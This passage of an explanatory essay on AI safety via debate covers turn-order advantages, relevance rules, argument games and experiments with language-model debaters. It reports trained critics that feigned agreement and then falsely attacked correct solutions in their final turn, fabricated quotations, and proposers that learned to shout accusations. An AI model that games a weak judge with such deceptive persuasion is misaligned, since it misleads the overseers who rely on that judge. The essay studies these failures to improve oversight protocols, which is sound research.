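Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy for real debate, because people make mistakes and trained debaters will not always find the best move. Real debates can also differ from the theorem in turn order. If two people each name a number and the larger one wins, whoever goes second can always win. This gives the right result if the second speaker is defending the true claim "for every number there is a larger one" or attacking the false claim "there is a number larger than every other". In the theorem, the designer chooses the judge and the turn order to suit the question, so the right side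 wins. A designer who has one judge for all questions can't do this, and then the last speaker may win simply by being last.

### How much the last word is worth

In feature debate, if both debaters play optimally, the judge's final belief is *L* when the last speaker wants it low and *H* when the last speaker wants it high. The best answers lie between *L* and *H*. Kovařík and Carey prove in Corollary 11 that if both debaters give best answers, the one who argues second gains *H* − *L*.

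Suppose *L* is 0.3, *H* is 0.5 and the debaters answer 0.35 and 0.45. If the debater who said 0.45 argues second, it raises the belief to 0.5, which is 0.05 from its own answer and 0.15 from its opponent's, so it gains 0.1. If the other debater argues second, it lowers the belief to 0.3 and gains the same 0.1. Neither answer is better, and the coin toss decides who wins.

The last-mover advantage can therefore be as large as *H* − *L*. This width also sets a minimum for the debate error. Since any answer between *L* and *H* may win, and the true answer must be at least half the width away from one end, some winning answer has an error of at least (*H* − *L*)/2. The minimum applies when the truth is exactly halfway between *L* and *H*. (Kovařík and Carey's printed formula for this midpoint has a minus sign where it needs a plus.)

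### Three switches and one light

An example adapted from Kovařík and Carey shows how large the advantage can get. Three switches control a light, which is on when an odd number of them are up. All three are up, so the light is on. Alice argues that it is on (answer 1) and Bob argues that it is off (answer 0). The judge can't see the light or the switches, and thinks each switch is up with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Each debater has one turn, in which it can reveal the position of one switch or something irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall.

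If nobody reveals a switch, the judge reasons that the light is on if exactly one switch is up or all three are. The probability is

3 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.243 + 0.001 = 0.244.

Once the judge knows that one switch is up, the light is on if the other two are both down or both up. The probability is

0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

If it knows that two switches are up, the light is on only if the third is up too, which has a probability of 0.1.

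| First speaker | First move | Best reply | Judge's final belief that the light is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Reveals a switch | Bob reveals another switch | 0.10 |
| Alice | Says something irrelevant | Bob says something irrelevant | 0.244 |
| Bob | Reveals a switch | Alice says something irrelevant | 0.82 |
| Bob | Says something irrelevant | Alice reveals a switch | 0.82 |

When Alice speaks first, her best choice is to say something irrelevant. The judge's final estimate is then about 0.24, and she loses by 0.512 under the scoring rule of feature debate. When she speaks last, the final estimate is 0.82 whatever Bob does, and she wins by 0.64. She is right in both cases, and neither debater makes a mistake.

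If the debaters could choose their answers, any answer between 0.244 and 0.82 would be a best answer. The true answer, 1, is outside this range, so the debate error is at least 0.18 and can reach 0.756.

The problem gets worse if the judge is more confident that switches are usually down. If it gives each switch a 0.01 probability of being up, instead of 0.1, its final belief is about 0.03 when Alice speaks first and 0.98 when she speaks last. Kovařík and Carey call debates like this unstable. The judge is almost certain after every statement, but changes its mind with each new switch.

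### Swapping the order as a test

Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple check for such failures, which is to run the debate twice, reversing the speaking order the second time, and compare the results. If the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. In the switch example, reversing the order changes the judge's belief by 0.576, so at least one best answer must be wrong by at least 0.288. A designer could find this out without knowing whether the light is on.

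A small difference proves much less. In the earlier example of a machine that must pass five safety tests, the judge ended at 1/8 whoever spoke first, although the true answer was 1. Order also has no effect when each fact is independent evidence, which is roughly true of the pros and cons of a car. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice has two facts, which multiply the odds in her favour by 4 and by 2, and Bob has one, which divides them by 3. With one turn each, the odds end at 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57, in either order. If the judge heard all three facts, the odds would be 8 to 3, or 0.73. The swap test would show no difference, even though the short debate gives the wrong probability.

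As a second check, Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If the judge's opinion is still changing with every new statement at the end, the debate has not settled the question.

They also reported a version of the swap test for their digit experiment, where the debaters took turns revealing pixels. In one setup, the liar named a false digit at the start and had to stick to it, and in another, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

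| Pixels shown | Liar's claim | Honest debater wins when moving first | Honest debater wins when moving second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One false digit, named at the start | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Any false digit | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | One false digit, named at the start | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Any false digit | 51.0% | 68.4% |

The honest debater did better moving second in all four cases. The difference was about 3 percentage points when the liar had to name a digit and 14 to 17 points otherwise. A liar who has named no digit can use the last pixel to push the judge towards whichever wrong answer the judge is by then closest to choosing. Requiring the liar to commit to an answer can therefore reduce the last-mover advantage without changing the order of turns.

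### Judges who favour the first speaker

In feature debate, the order of the facts does not affect the judge, so the last speaker's only advantage is that it can choose its move after seeing all the others. Real judges may also show position bias, giving more weight to a statement because it came first or last. Kovařík and Carey note that this can favour the first speaker, who frames the question for the judge.

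*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* had 369 human judges read debates about detective stories. Each debate had six speeches, with one side speaking first and the other having the last word. When the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, 63% of judges chose correctly, compared with 41% when it had the last word. In the debates that contained no deliberate attempt to exploit a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%, though only 72 judges read those.

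These differences look very large, but they come from only four stories. The true side spoke first in two and second in the other two, and the researchers never reversed the order within a story. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy ranged from 29% on the hardest story to 72% on the easiest. If the truth came first in the two easier stories, their difficulty could account for much of the difference. Showing each story in both orders would separate the effect of turn order from the effect of difficulty.

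Language models differ in how much the order affects them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about Covid and the climate, whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's judgments more than those of the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in online debates and compared their rankings with those from a formal method. How closely the rankings agreed depended on whether an argument came early or late in the debate. Giving the models worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect.

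When speakers take turns, swapping their order mixes position bias with the advantage of replying. *When Order Matters* (2026), which examines first-speaker bias among language models that discuss a question in turn, also distinguishes these two effects. A new order changes the statements themselves, because each model responds to what came before. To measure position bias alone, a designer can have both debaters write without seeing each other's statements and then show the judge the same two texts in each order, so that any change in the verdict must come from the judge.

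### Ways to even out the order

The simplest remedy is to choose the order at random. Each debater then has the same chance of speaking last, so neither role has an advantage over many debates. But the outcome of each debate still depends on who speaks last. In the switch example, the judge ends at 0.244 half the time and at 0.82 the other half, an average of 0.532.

The debaters' answers also depend on when they learn the order. In feature debate they state their answers before a coin toss decides who speaks first. If the order were fixed in advance, the last speaker would want an answer far from its opponent's, because it gains the distance between them, and the first speaker would want to be close. Kovařík and Carey show that the last speaker would then choose *L* or *H* with equal probability. In the switch example it would answer 0.244 or 0.82, while the first speaker could limit its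 loss by answering 0.532, halfway between them.

Irving and colleagues suggest three further remedies. The first is to hold two debates on the same question, so that each debater speaks first once, and have the judge decide who did better overall. This treats the debaters equally but gives the judge twice as much to read. The second is borrowed from the board game Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points. A debate could give the disadvantaged speaker a similar bonus if the judge awarded scores instead of naming a winner. But the right bonus depends on the question. It would be zero for the pros and cons of the car and very large for the three switches, so a fixed bonus would create new unfairness.

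Irving and colleagues' third suggestion is simultaneous turns, though they warn that such a game may be noisier and harder to learn. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Each can answer the other's points in the next round, so points made in the final round go unanswered.

The switch example shows why. Suppose that Alice and Bob choose their single moves at the same time, and that if both reveal a switch, they reveal different ones. Alice wants exactly one of them to reveal a switch, since this takes the judge to 0.82, while Bob wants both or neither to reveal one. Each could exploit a predictable opponent, so both have to randomize. In equilibrium, each reveals a switch with probability 4/9. The judge then ends at 0.82 about 49% of the time, at 0.244 about 31% and at 0.10 about 20%, which averages exactly 0.5.

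This is fair to both debaters, but the judge does no better than under random order. These remedies stop the turn order from favoring one side, but they don't solve the underlying problem that the judge sees too little to know whether the light is on. With three turns, Alice could reveal all the switches, and the order would no longer matter.

A compromise is to let debaters take turns until the end and then have both write a final statement at the same time. They can answer each other in detail for most of the debate, and neither can tailor its closing to the other's. However, each could still save a new argument for its final statement, when the other can no longer answer it. To address this, designers could also ban new arguments in late speeches.

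Random order is also difficult to apply when one side proposes an answer and the other criticizes it, because the proposal has to come first. The designer can still decide whether the debate ends with the critic or with a rebuttal from the proposer.

### Experiments with untrained debaters

Early experiments with language models gave little sign that turn order mattered. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared simultaneous turns with sequential ones, in which the second debater saw the first debater's argument before writing its own. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 were each assigned one of two answers to defend, and the judges were equally capable or weaker models. The nine sets of questions included reading comprehension, mathematics and logic. The researchers thought that sequential turns might favor the second debater, because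 the first could not answer its final argument. They found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

Khan and colleagues had recommended judging every question twice, with the order of the answers reversed, because their judge models had a position bias, systematically favouring either the first or the second answer. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that judges often had this bias, and that it was stronger in debates than when judges answered without one. But using both orders did not make judges significantly more accurate on average, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomizing the order is enough, which requires half as many judgments.

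Turn style may have had no significant effect because the debaters made little use of their replies. In the same experiments, cutting the debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference. If the judges learned nothing from the later speeches, who spoke last would hardly matter. The researchers warned that this might change if models learned through training to use later rounds to attack what their opponents had just said.

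Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters in a format without a last speaker. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, argued about a story that the judge could not read. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then read both openings and wrote a second speech, again without seeing the other's. The judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw the debaters in random order. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher after the debaters had trained against copies of themselves.

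This result shows that training can help when both sides speak at once, but not what a trained debater would do with the last word. Replies may also have contributed little here. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches for both answers from models that had never seen an opponent's arguments, and this closed most of the gap in accuracy between debate and a single adviser. Much of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides, not from their replies to each other.

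### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

A training study from July 2026 shows what debaters may learn when one of them always speaks last. In its format, called propose-critique-decide, a proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic responds and a judge accepts or rejects the solution. In the longer version, the proposer answers the critique and the critic then makes a final statement. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, trained by self-play on competition problems, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

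In the longer version, the critic learned to start by saying that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. In its last turn, the critic then declared in strong language that the solution was wrong or incomplete. After the first 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. When the researchers replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, the same thing happened more slowly and to a lesser degree.

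They attribute the false attacks to two features of the game. The critic always spoke last, and it earned its reward only when the judge rejected a solution, so it had no reason to be honest about a correct one. They suggest penalizing spurious critiques and making final statements simultaneous, but tested neither in this study. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or only lead the critic to a subtler trick.

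Despite all this, the proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate, probably because of how the proposer was rewarded. Training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above their average. A critic that persuades the judge to reject nearly everything lowers the scores of all eight. But if the judge still accepts, say, 10% of correct solutions and only 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions will score better on average and training will favour them. If the judge rejected every solution, the proposer would learn nothing.

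The study is weak evidence that debate improves answers. The researchers reported results from one random seed, and they had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for training without a critic. Accuracy rose under every method, including training without a critic. Debate did better than that method when the judge was weak, but the difference disappeared with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues, who discuss the study in their 2026 training paper, add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why the researchers limited each response to 768 tokens (word fragments), which made the debaters artificially weaker.

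The evidence for the critic's tactic is stronger, because the researchers could see the tactic in the transcripts and it appeared with both judges. It shows that training can produce such a strategy, though one seed isn't enough to tell how often it will.

Kenton and colleagues saw no such reversal in their 2026 experiments, but their formats did not allow for one. The critic spoke only once in their basic debate, after the solution, and a longer version ended with a rebuttal from the proposer. Preliminary runs with their standard judge showed no benefit from this rebuttal. The rebuttal did make both the judge's decisions and the proposer's answers more accurate with a judge weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. A critic that spoke last to this weak judge made up quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem.

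This suggests that letting the proposer answer protects a weak judge. However, the longer version changed two things at once, adding a speech and letting the proposer speak last instead of the critic. The proposer did not behave much better in its final turn, where it learned to write in capital letters and accuse the critic.

### Why training may reveal the problem

The July 2026 result need not contradict the experiments of 2024, because an untrained model may have the last word and never learn to exploit it. A debater that agrees with its opponent first and attacks later gives up its first speech for an advantage two turns later. A model that has only been given a description of the rules is unlikely to do this. During training, a model tries many strategies and the winning ones are reinforced, so a tactic that is very rare at first can become the critic's normal behaviour.

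Best-of-N sampling covers only part of this gap. It can find a trick that the model already sometimes produces, but it will probably miss one that the model would almost never produce before training.

The models' earlier training may also hide the problem. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers had already trained their debaters to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Rewards for winning can override that honesty training. In the 2026 experiments, some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to make the best case against every solution. Early in training they frequently conceded, but after training both kinds attacked nearly every solution and often objected to details in the wording of the problem.

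Designers would therefore need to repeat the swap test as the debaters change, not just run it once before training. Irving and colleagues suggest watching for a debater that suddenly starts to win whenever it speaks first. A proposer and a critic can't trade places, but the designer can record the judge's verdict before and after the final speech. If that speech increasingly turns the judge against solutions the designer knows are correct, the critic is learning to win with attacks that the proposer has no chance to answer.

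## Which replies count as relevant

A debater can also win with attacks that the opponent can answer, if answering them uses up turns the opponent needed for something else.

### True facts that waste turns

Kovařík and Carey construct such a case in feature debate by adding an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to the question. Suppose a boat is fit to sail if it has passed a hull test and an engine test. The judge thinks the boat has a one-half chance of having passed each test. It has in fact passed both. Alice argues that the boat is fit and has two turns, so she can reveal both results and prove her claim.

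Now suppose that two rare defects, a fuel line from a faulty batch and a cracked rudder, would also make the boat unfit unless repaired. The judge gives each defect and each repair a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the defects hardly affect its starting belief. This boat had both defects, and both were repaired.

| Speaker | Fact revealed | Judge's belief that the boat is fit |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | About 0.25 |
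| Bob | The fuel line came from a faulty batch | 0.00025 |
| Alice | A mechanic replaced the fuel line | About 0.25 |
| Bob | The rudder cracked | 0.00025 |
| Alice | A welder repaired the rudder | 0.25 |

Alice has used both turns to restore the judge's initial opinion, and the judge never hears about the tests. If she had ignored either defect, she would have done far worse. Kovařík and Carey also describe a stronger version in which the fix has several parts. If Alice had to show that the mechanic replaced the fuel line, tested it and had it certified, she would need three turns to answer one statement by Bob.

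Banning statements that are irrelevant in the ordinary sense would not help, because each of Bob's facts changed the judge's belief a thousandfold. They waste time only because Alice has an answer to each one, and Bob knows this. Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. Most designers instead restrict which replies a debater may make.

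| Rule | Who enforces it | How a debater can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A reply must attack the opponent's last statement | A program, if debaters label what each statement attacks; otherwise the judge | Demand a reason for every premise |
| A reply must change who is winning | A program, using the same labels | Demand reasons, or raise problems that the opponent has to fix |
| Each round narrows to one disputed claim | Software controls the rounds, and the judge decides the final claim | Use a phrase with two meanings |
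| No new arguments late in the debate | The judge | Hint at many points early and develop one at the end |

### Attacking the last statement

The strictest of these rules allows a debater to respond only to what the opponent has just said. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, describes a game of this kind from formal logic. One player puts forward an argument, and from then on each player must defeat the other's latest argument or lose. This rule would stop Bob from stalling. After Alice says that a mechanic replaced the fuel line, Bob would have to attack that statement instead of moving on to the rudder.

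The rule depends on what counts as an attack. Schweimeier and Schroeder, in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, distinguish contradicting an argument's conclusion from contradicting an assumption behind it. In one of their examples, a school bus has reached a railway crossing. One argument is that the bus may cross, because a driver wearing glasses sees no train, so no train is coming. The other is that the bus should wait, because nobody has established that the track is clear. The two conclusions contradict each other, but the argument for crossing also contradicts the assumption behind the argument for waiting, since it establishes that the track is clear.

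If one argument's conclusion contradicts another's, the second also contradicts the first. If contradicting a conclusion were enough for a legal reply, two debaters could keep contradicting each other until the debate ended in a draw. Requiring an attack on an assumption avoids this. Schweimeier and Schroeder's framework also lets a designer set different requirements for the two sides.

However, a strict reply rule can prevent a debater from making a good argument. Suppose Paul is trying to convince Olga that his car is safe.

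1. Paul says that the car is safe because it has airbags.
2. Olga objects that these airbags sometimes inflate without cause.
3. Paul replies that the maker has fixed this, and that they now inflate only at high speed.

Olga will drive only in town, where the airbags won't protect her, so Paul's reply gives her a new reason to doubt his first statement. But the rule requires her to attack his latest statement, which is true. She could not have made her argument earlier, because she did not know about the fix. Prakken shows that rules allowing only one reply to each statement can be unfair in this way, because a debater may get the information for the best reply after the chance to make it has passed.

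The rule also does little to stop a debater from delaying. If asking for a reason counts as an attack, the debater can question every premise, and each answer will contain new premises to question.

### Changing who is winning

Prakken's alternative lets a debater reply to any earlier statement if the reply changes who is currently winning. He illustrates this with another conversation between Paul and Olga.

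| Speaker | Statement | Paul's first claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | My car is safe | Stands |
| Olga | Why? | Falls |
| Paul | It has an airbag | Stands |
| Olga | Newspapers report airbags inflating without cause | Falls |
| Paul | Newspapers are unreliable about technology | Stands |
| Olga | The car's top speed is very high | Falls |

A program computes the last column by working backwards from the latest replies. A statement stands if the opponent has conceded it or if every attack on it has fallen. Otherwise it falls. Paul is winning while his first claim stands; otherwise Olga is. As soon as a reply changes who is winning, the other player must speak.

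Olga's last statement doesn't answer Paul's point about newspapers, so the stricter rule would forbid it. Prakken's rule allows it because it puts her back in the lead. Prakken's rule would forbid an attack on an argument that the opponent has abandoned. If Paul had withdrawn his airbag argument and defended the car by pointing to its good brakes, Olga could not cite another article about airbags, because it would not put her back in the lead.

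Parsons, McBurney and colleagues (2007) compared tests of this kind in *On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues*. They proved that a reply can change the status of the opening argument without connecting to the latest statement, and that the reverse is also possible. For example, Olga changed the winner without answering the latest statement. If she had raised both the airbags and the top speed, Paul could have answered her point about speed and still been losing because of the airbags. Both kinds of reply pass a looser test, which requires only that a chain of attacks connect the reply to the opening argument.

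Prakken also proves that his rule gives the logically correct winner if the debate is finite, nobody has conceded anything, and the players have made every relevant argument that their combined statements support. Under these conditions, Paul is winning exactly when the premises that survived questioning support his claim. The proof covers only what follows from those premises, which may still be false.

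Prakken offers a weaker rule for settings such as parliaments, where speakers can't reply immediately. A speaker may make several attacks in one turn if each attack gives the speaker a new way to win or removes one of the opponent's. Olga could raise the airbags and the top speed together, and Paul would have to answer both. This rule seems better suited to AI debaters who write long speeches, but it also makes stalling easier. Bob could list ten repaired defects in one speech, and Alice would have to deal with all of them.

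Bob's replies count as relevant even under the stricter version. His fact about the fuel line puts him ahead, Alice's answer puts her back in the lead, and his fact about the rudder puts him ahead again. A "why?" also passes, as Olga's first reply shows. Because the test depends only on the debate's structure, the argument that someone owes Prakken 50,000 dollars because the earth is round would pass too, and a judge would have to reject it on other grounds.

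### What the choice of reply reveals

Under both rules, whether a reply is good depends only on what it attacks. A sceptical judge could also infer something from the replies a debater did not make. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied how a judge should make such inferences when time is short.

In one of their examples, Alice argues that television channel A is better than channel B, and Bob argues the opposite. An expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, and each report recommends one of the channels. The better channel is the one that wins on most days. Alice and Bob have both read all five reports. They can't lie, and they can cite only reports that favour their own side. The judge has time to hear two reports in total and must decide in advance which combinations will persuade it.

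There are 32 possible combinations of recommendations. For each of three formats, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that gives the wrong decision for the fewest combinations.

| Format | What the judge hears | Fewest wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | Two reports from Alice | 4 |
| Simultaneous | One report from each, chosen without seeing the other's | 5 |
| Sequential | One report from Alice, then one from Bob | 3 |

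With one speaker, the best rule is to believe Alice only if she can show favourable reports from any two days from Monday to Wednesday, or from both Thursday and Friday. Whenever she has at least three favourable reports, two of them form an acceptable pair, so she never loses when she is right. She wins wrongly only when she has exactly two favourable reports and they form one of the four acceptable pairs. Accepting any two favourable reports would give the wrong result in all ten cases where she has exactly two.

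In the simultaneous format, each debater sometimes has to guess what the other will say. Under the best rule Glazer and Rubinstein give, the decision has an even chance of being wrong in ten combinations, which they count as five wrong decisions. The judge also can't learn anything from how Bob answers Alice.

Under the best sequential rule, after Alice cites a day, Bob wins only if he can cite one of the days listed beside it.

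| Alice cites | Bob must answer with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose Alice cites Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday. Bob knew that citing Tuesday would have won, so he would have cited it if he could. The judge can conclude that Tuesday favours Alice. That gives her two days to Bob's one, and she needs only one of the remaining two, so the chance that she is right is three-quarters.

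If Alice had cited Wednesday and Bob had answered with Monday, Bob would also have lost. Neither report is a good answer to the other, although all five reports are equally informative. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule has pairs like this. A rule with only three wrong decisions can have at most eight winning replies, and five days form ten pairs, so in at least two pairs neither day answers the other.

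People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students which report they would use to answer Tuesday's report if those from Wednesday and Thursday both favoured them. About 69% chose Wednesday. In another question, the students had to show that education was improving in most capitals, after an opponent had shown that it was getting worse in Bangkok. Half of the 38 students chose Manila for their reply, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels each drew at most 21%. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that answering Bangkok with Brussels sounds like an admission that things are bad in Manila too. They consider these small surveys suggestive and say that more experiments are needed.

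A relevance rule that is easy to state and sounds reasonable can work much less well than the best rule, and can even make a debate less accurate than hearing one side. For example, if the judge requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East, the debate leads to seven wrong decisions. Letting one debater speak alone and asking for two cities from the same group leads to only four.

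Glazer and Rubinstein also found a way to avoid errors while revealing only one report. Alice names three days that she says favour her, without showing any reports, and Bob wins only if he can produce a report that contradicts her about one of them. If three days do favour Alice, she names them and Bob has no such report. Otherwise, her claim about at least one of the days is false, and Bob can show that day's report. This works because Alice can now make claims without proving them, and the judge checks only the claim that Bob disputes.

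### Narrowing the debate to one claim

A team at OpenAI developed a more elaborate version of this idea in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people about short but confusing physics problems. In one problem, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the debaters argue about whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a wrong one.

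At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers showed these debates to workers hired online, who tended to rush. They then tried intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The researchers therefore wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read and decide. A smaller improvement over guessing would not have convinced them that honesty had a systematic advantage.

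Dishonest debaters often got away with not answering questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what varying density meant and added a question of its own. Judges struggled to track which questions the debaters had answered.

Dishonest debaters could also mislead using only true claims. They broke the problem down in the wrong way, so that these claims led to the wrong answer. When the dishonest case was presented well, honest debaters did worse by only attacking it than by presenting a case of their own.

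The new rules gave both debaters the same tasks and narrowed the debate in each round.

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. At the same time, each writes an argument made up of two to four supporting claims, within a limit of 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
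4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When there are no challenged objections left, or the debate has reached its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is better with or without the objection.

A debater can no longer change the subject when the opponent finds a weak point, and the judge doesn't have to weigh two long cases against each other. Stalling also becomes risky. If Bob objects that the boat's fuel line is faulty, Alice can challenge the objection and say that a mechanic replaced it. If the next round is about this objection and the judge accepts her answer, Bob loses the debate. A three-part fix is no longer a problem either, because Alice can claim all three parts at once and Bob has to choose one to dispute.

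Barnes and colleagues did not specify how to choose between several challenged objections. To be cautious, they let the dishonest debater choose in their tests, so the honest debater had to be able to win on any disputed point.

The main remaining problem was ambiguity. In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, and the debater says two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If this range includes 5, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has counted 5 twice, because the range below also includes it. If the range excludes 5, the double counting disappears, but the claim is false. By leaving the phrase vague, the debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that makes that part true.

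One question settles the meaning of "between", but the physics debates contained phrases whose meaning was much harder to settle. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air together if the opponent disputed the spill, but only the ice if the opponent disputed the extra displacement. An honest debater had trouble explaining this switch in 250 characters. Barnes and colleagues tried to solve the problem with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate.

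They did not report that the new rules reached the 90% target. They were still finding failures so easily that they mostly tested the rules among themselves instead of recruiting outside judges and debaters. Their work therefore describes in detail how unstructured debates fail, but gives little evidence of how often narrowing leads the judge to the right answer.

### No new arguments late in the debate

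Competitive debaters have dealt with some of these tactics for decades. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), written by a former competitor, proposes borrowing from American policy debate, in which two teams of two argue for and against a proposition. It responds to the propose-critique-decide study, in which the critic learned to attack last.

In the first half of a policy debate, the speakers present their arguments, and in the second half they may only continue arguments that somebody has already raised.

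| Half | Order of speeches | Length of each speech |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive speeches | For, against, for, against | 8 minutes in high school, 9 in college, with 3 minutes of questions after each |
| Rebuttals | Against, for, against, for | 5 minutes in high school, 6 in college |

The order reverses halfway through, so the team arguing for the proposition speaks both first and last. In exchange, it has to answer two opposing speeches in a row. In high school debates, it has 5 minutes to reply to 13 minutes of argument.

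The ban relies on judges, who know to ignore a new topic in the final speech. It doesn't prevent stalling in the first half and may even encourage it, because a team can't later use an argument it left out early. Policy debaters already speak at about 300 words per minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. The former competitor asks whether AI debaters with a length limit would develop a compressed, inhuman language.

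Two researchers with debating experience doubted that AI debate would gain much from copying human formats. David Africa, who won a major international tournament, argued in the discussion of the proposal that these formats are more useful for learning how debate fails than as models to copy. Competitors start to speak very quickly or misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it, and Africa saw something similar in experiments with AI debaters. He also expects AI debates to look very different from human ones after heavy training. Extra roles and rules could make AI debates harder to analyse and might weaken the benefit of training a model against copies of itself.

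Ethan Elasky, who has also tested debate on code and logic problems, objected on complexity-theory grounds. Human debaters have to present their whole case in their opening speeches, whereas AI debaters can follow a single branch of the argument. Citing Barnes, Elasky said that presenting everything at the start restricts the judge to questions in a class called MA, which is like NP except that the judge may also use randomness. Debate can reach PSPACE only if the debaters build their arguments as they go. Elasky added that competitive pressure has turned some human formats into games where debaters often don't discuss the announced topic at all.

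The former competitor accepted much of this but argued that AI debaters are already exploiting the rules, and that people have refined the rules of competitive debate in response to the same problem. If those rules have flaws, designers could fix them instead of returning to a simpler format. The proposal includes no experiments, and its defender suggested comparing a format based on policy debate with a simpler one to see which works better.

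Elasky also proposed a more flexible version of the ban for debates in free text. Each side should present its full case at the start. After that, a debater may make an argument only if it responds directly to something new. For example, a critic that had called a solution correct could not claim in its last speech that the third step was wrong, because it could have said so earlier. It could still attack a new claim in the proposer's rebuttal.

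The judge would have to enforce this rule, and Elasky suggests instructing or training it to do so. A weak judge may find it easier to check whether an objection is new than whether it is correct, since it only has to compare the objection with the earlier speeches. But a critic could get around the rule by writing in its first speech that several steps look doubtful, then presenting its real attack at the end as an explanation of that remark. A strict judge would reject that explanation, but it could also reject a valid objection from an honest critic that noticed a mistake late, and then accept a wrong answer.

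For debates that narrow from round to round, Elasky pointed to a different remedy, which Barnes and Christiano had suggested in 2020. Either debater can give up some of its reward to add another round, and if both want one, one is chosen at random to give up the reward. If Bob ends with a false attack, Alice can add a round to answer it. Nobody has to decide whether the attack was new, but an honest debater may lose reward repeatedly if its opponent keeps making false attacks.

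## Bans on repeating an argument

A debater with nothing new to say can fill its turns by repeating an old point. If Bob keeps making the same objection and Alice keeps giving the same answer, the debate could go on forever. A ban on repetition prevents this when the supply of arguments is finite, because a debater who may use each argument only once eventually runs out, and the debate ends.

A ban can also change which claim wins. If two arguments contradict each other and only one side may repeat itself, that side will outlast the other. Researchers in formal argumentation, a field that spans logic and computer science, have worked out which claims win under different versions of the ban.

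### Argument games

Formal argumentation usually starts from an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. An argument game is a debate on such a framework. The proponent opens with the argument it wants to defend, and the opponent tries to defeat it, much like the proposer and the critic in AI debate. *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics* (Frtús, 2014) sums up the simplest version as "the one who has the last word laughs best": each player must attack the other's last argument, and a player who cannot move loses.

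In a debate with a fixed number of turns, the last speaker may win only because the opponent has no turn left. In an argument game, a player loses by having no legal reply on their turn. This means no judge has to decide who won, but the result depends on which replies the rules allow.

Winning one game may prove little. Suppose a claim faces two objections, and the proponent can refute only the weaker one. If the opponent chooses that one, the proponent wins. Caminada explains in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* that, in this simple version, the proponent establishes its claim only if it has a winning strategy, meaning that it can win whatever the opponent does.

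### Two witnesses who accuse each other

Suppose two witnesses, Carol and Dave, each say that the other is unreliable. One argument is that Carol is reliable, so Dave is not. The other is that Dave is reliable, so Carol is not. Each argument attacks the other, and there are no other arguments. Alice, the proponent, wants to defend Carol.

Alice, the proponent, loses if she is not allowed to repeat an argument. She cites Carol, and Bob replies by citing Dave. The only argument against Dave is Carol's, which Alice has already used.

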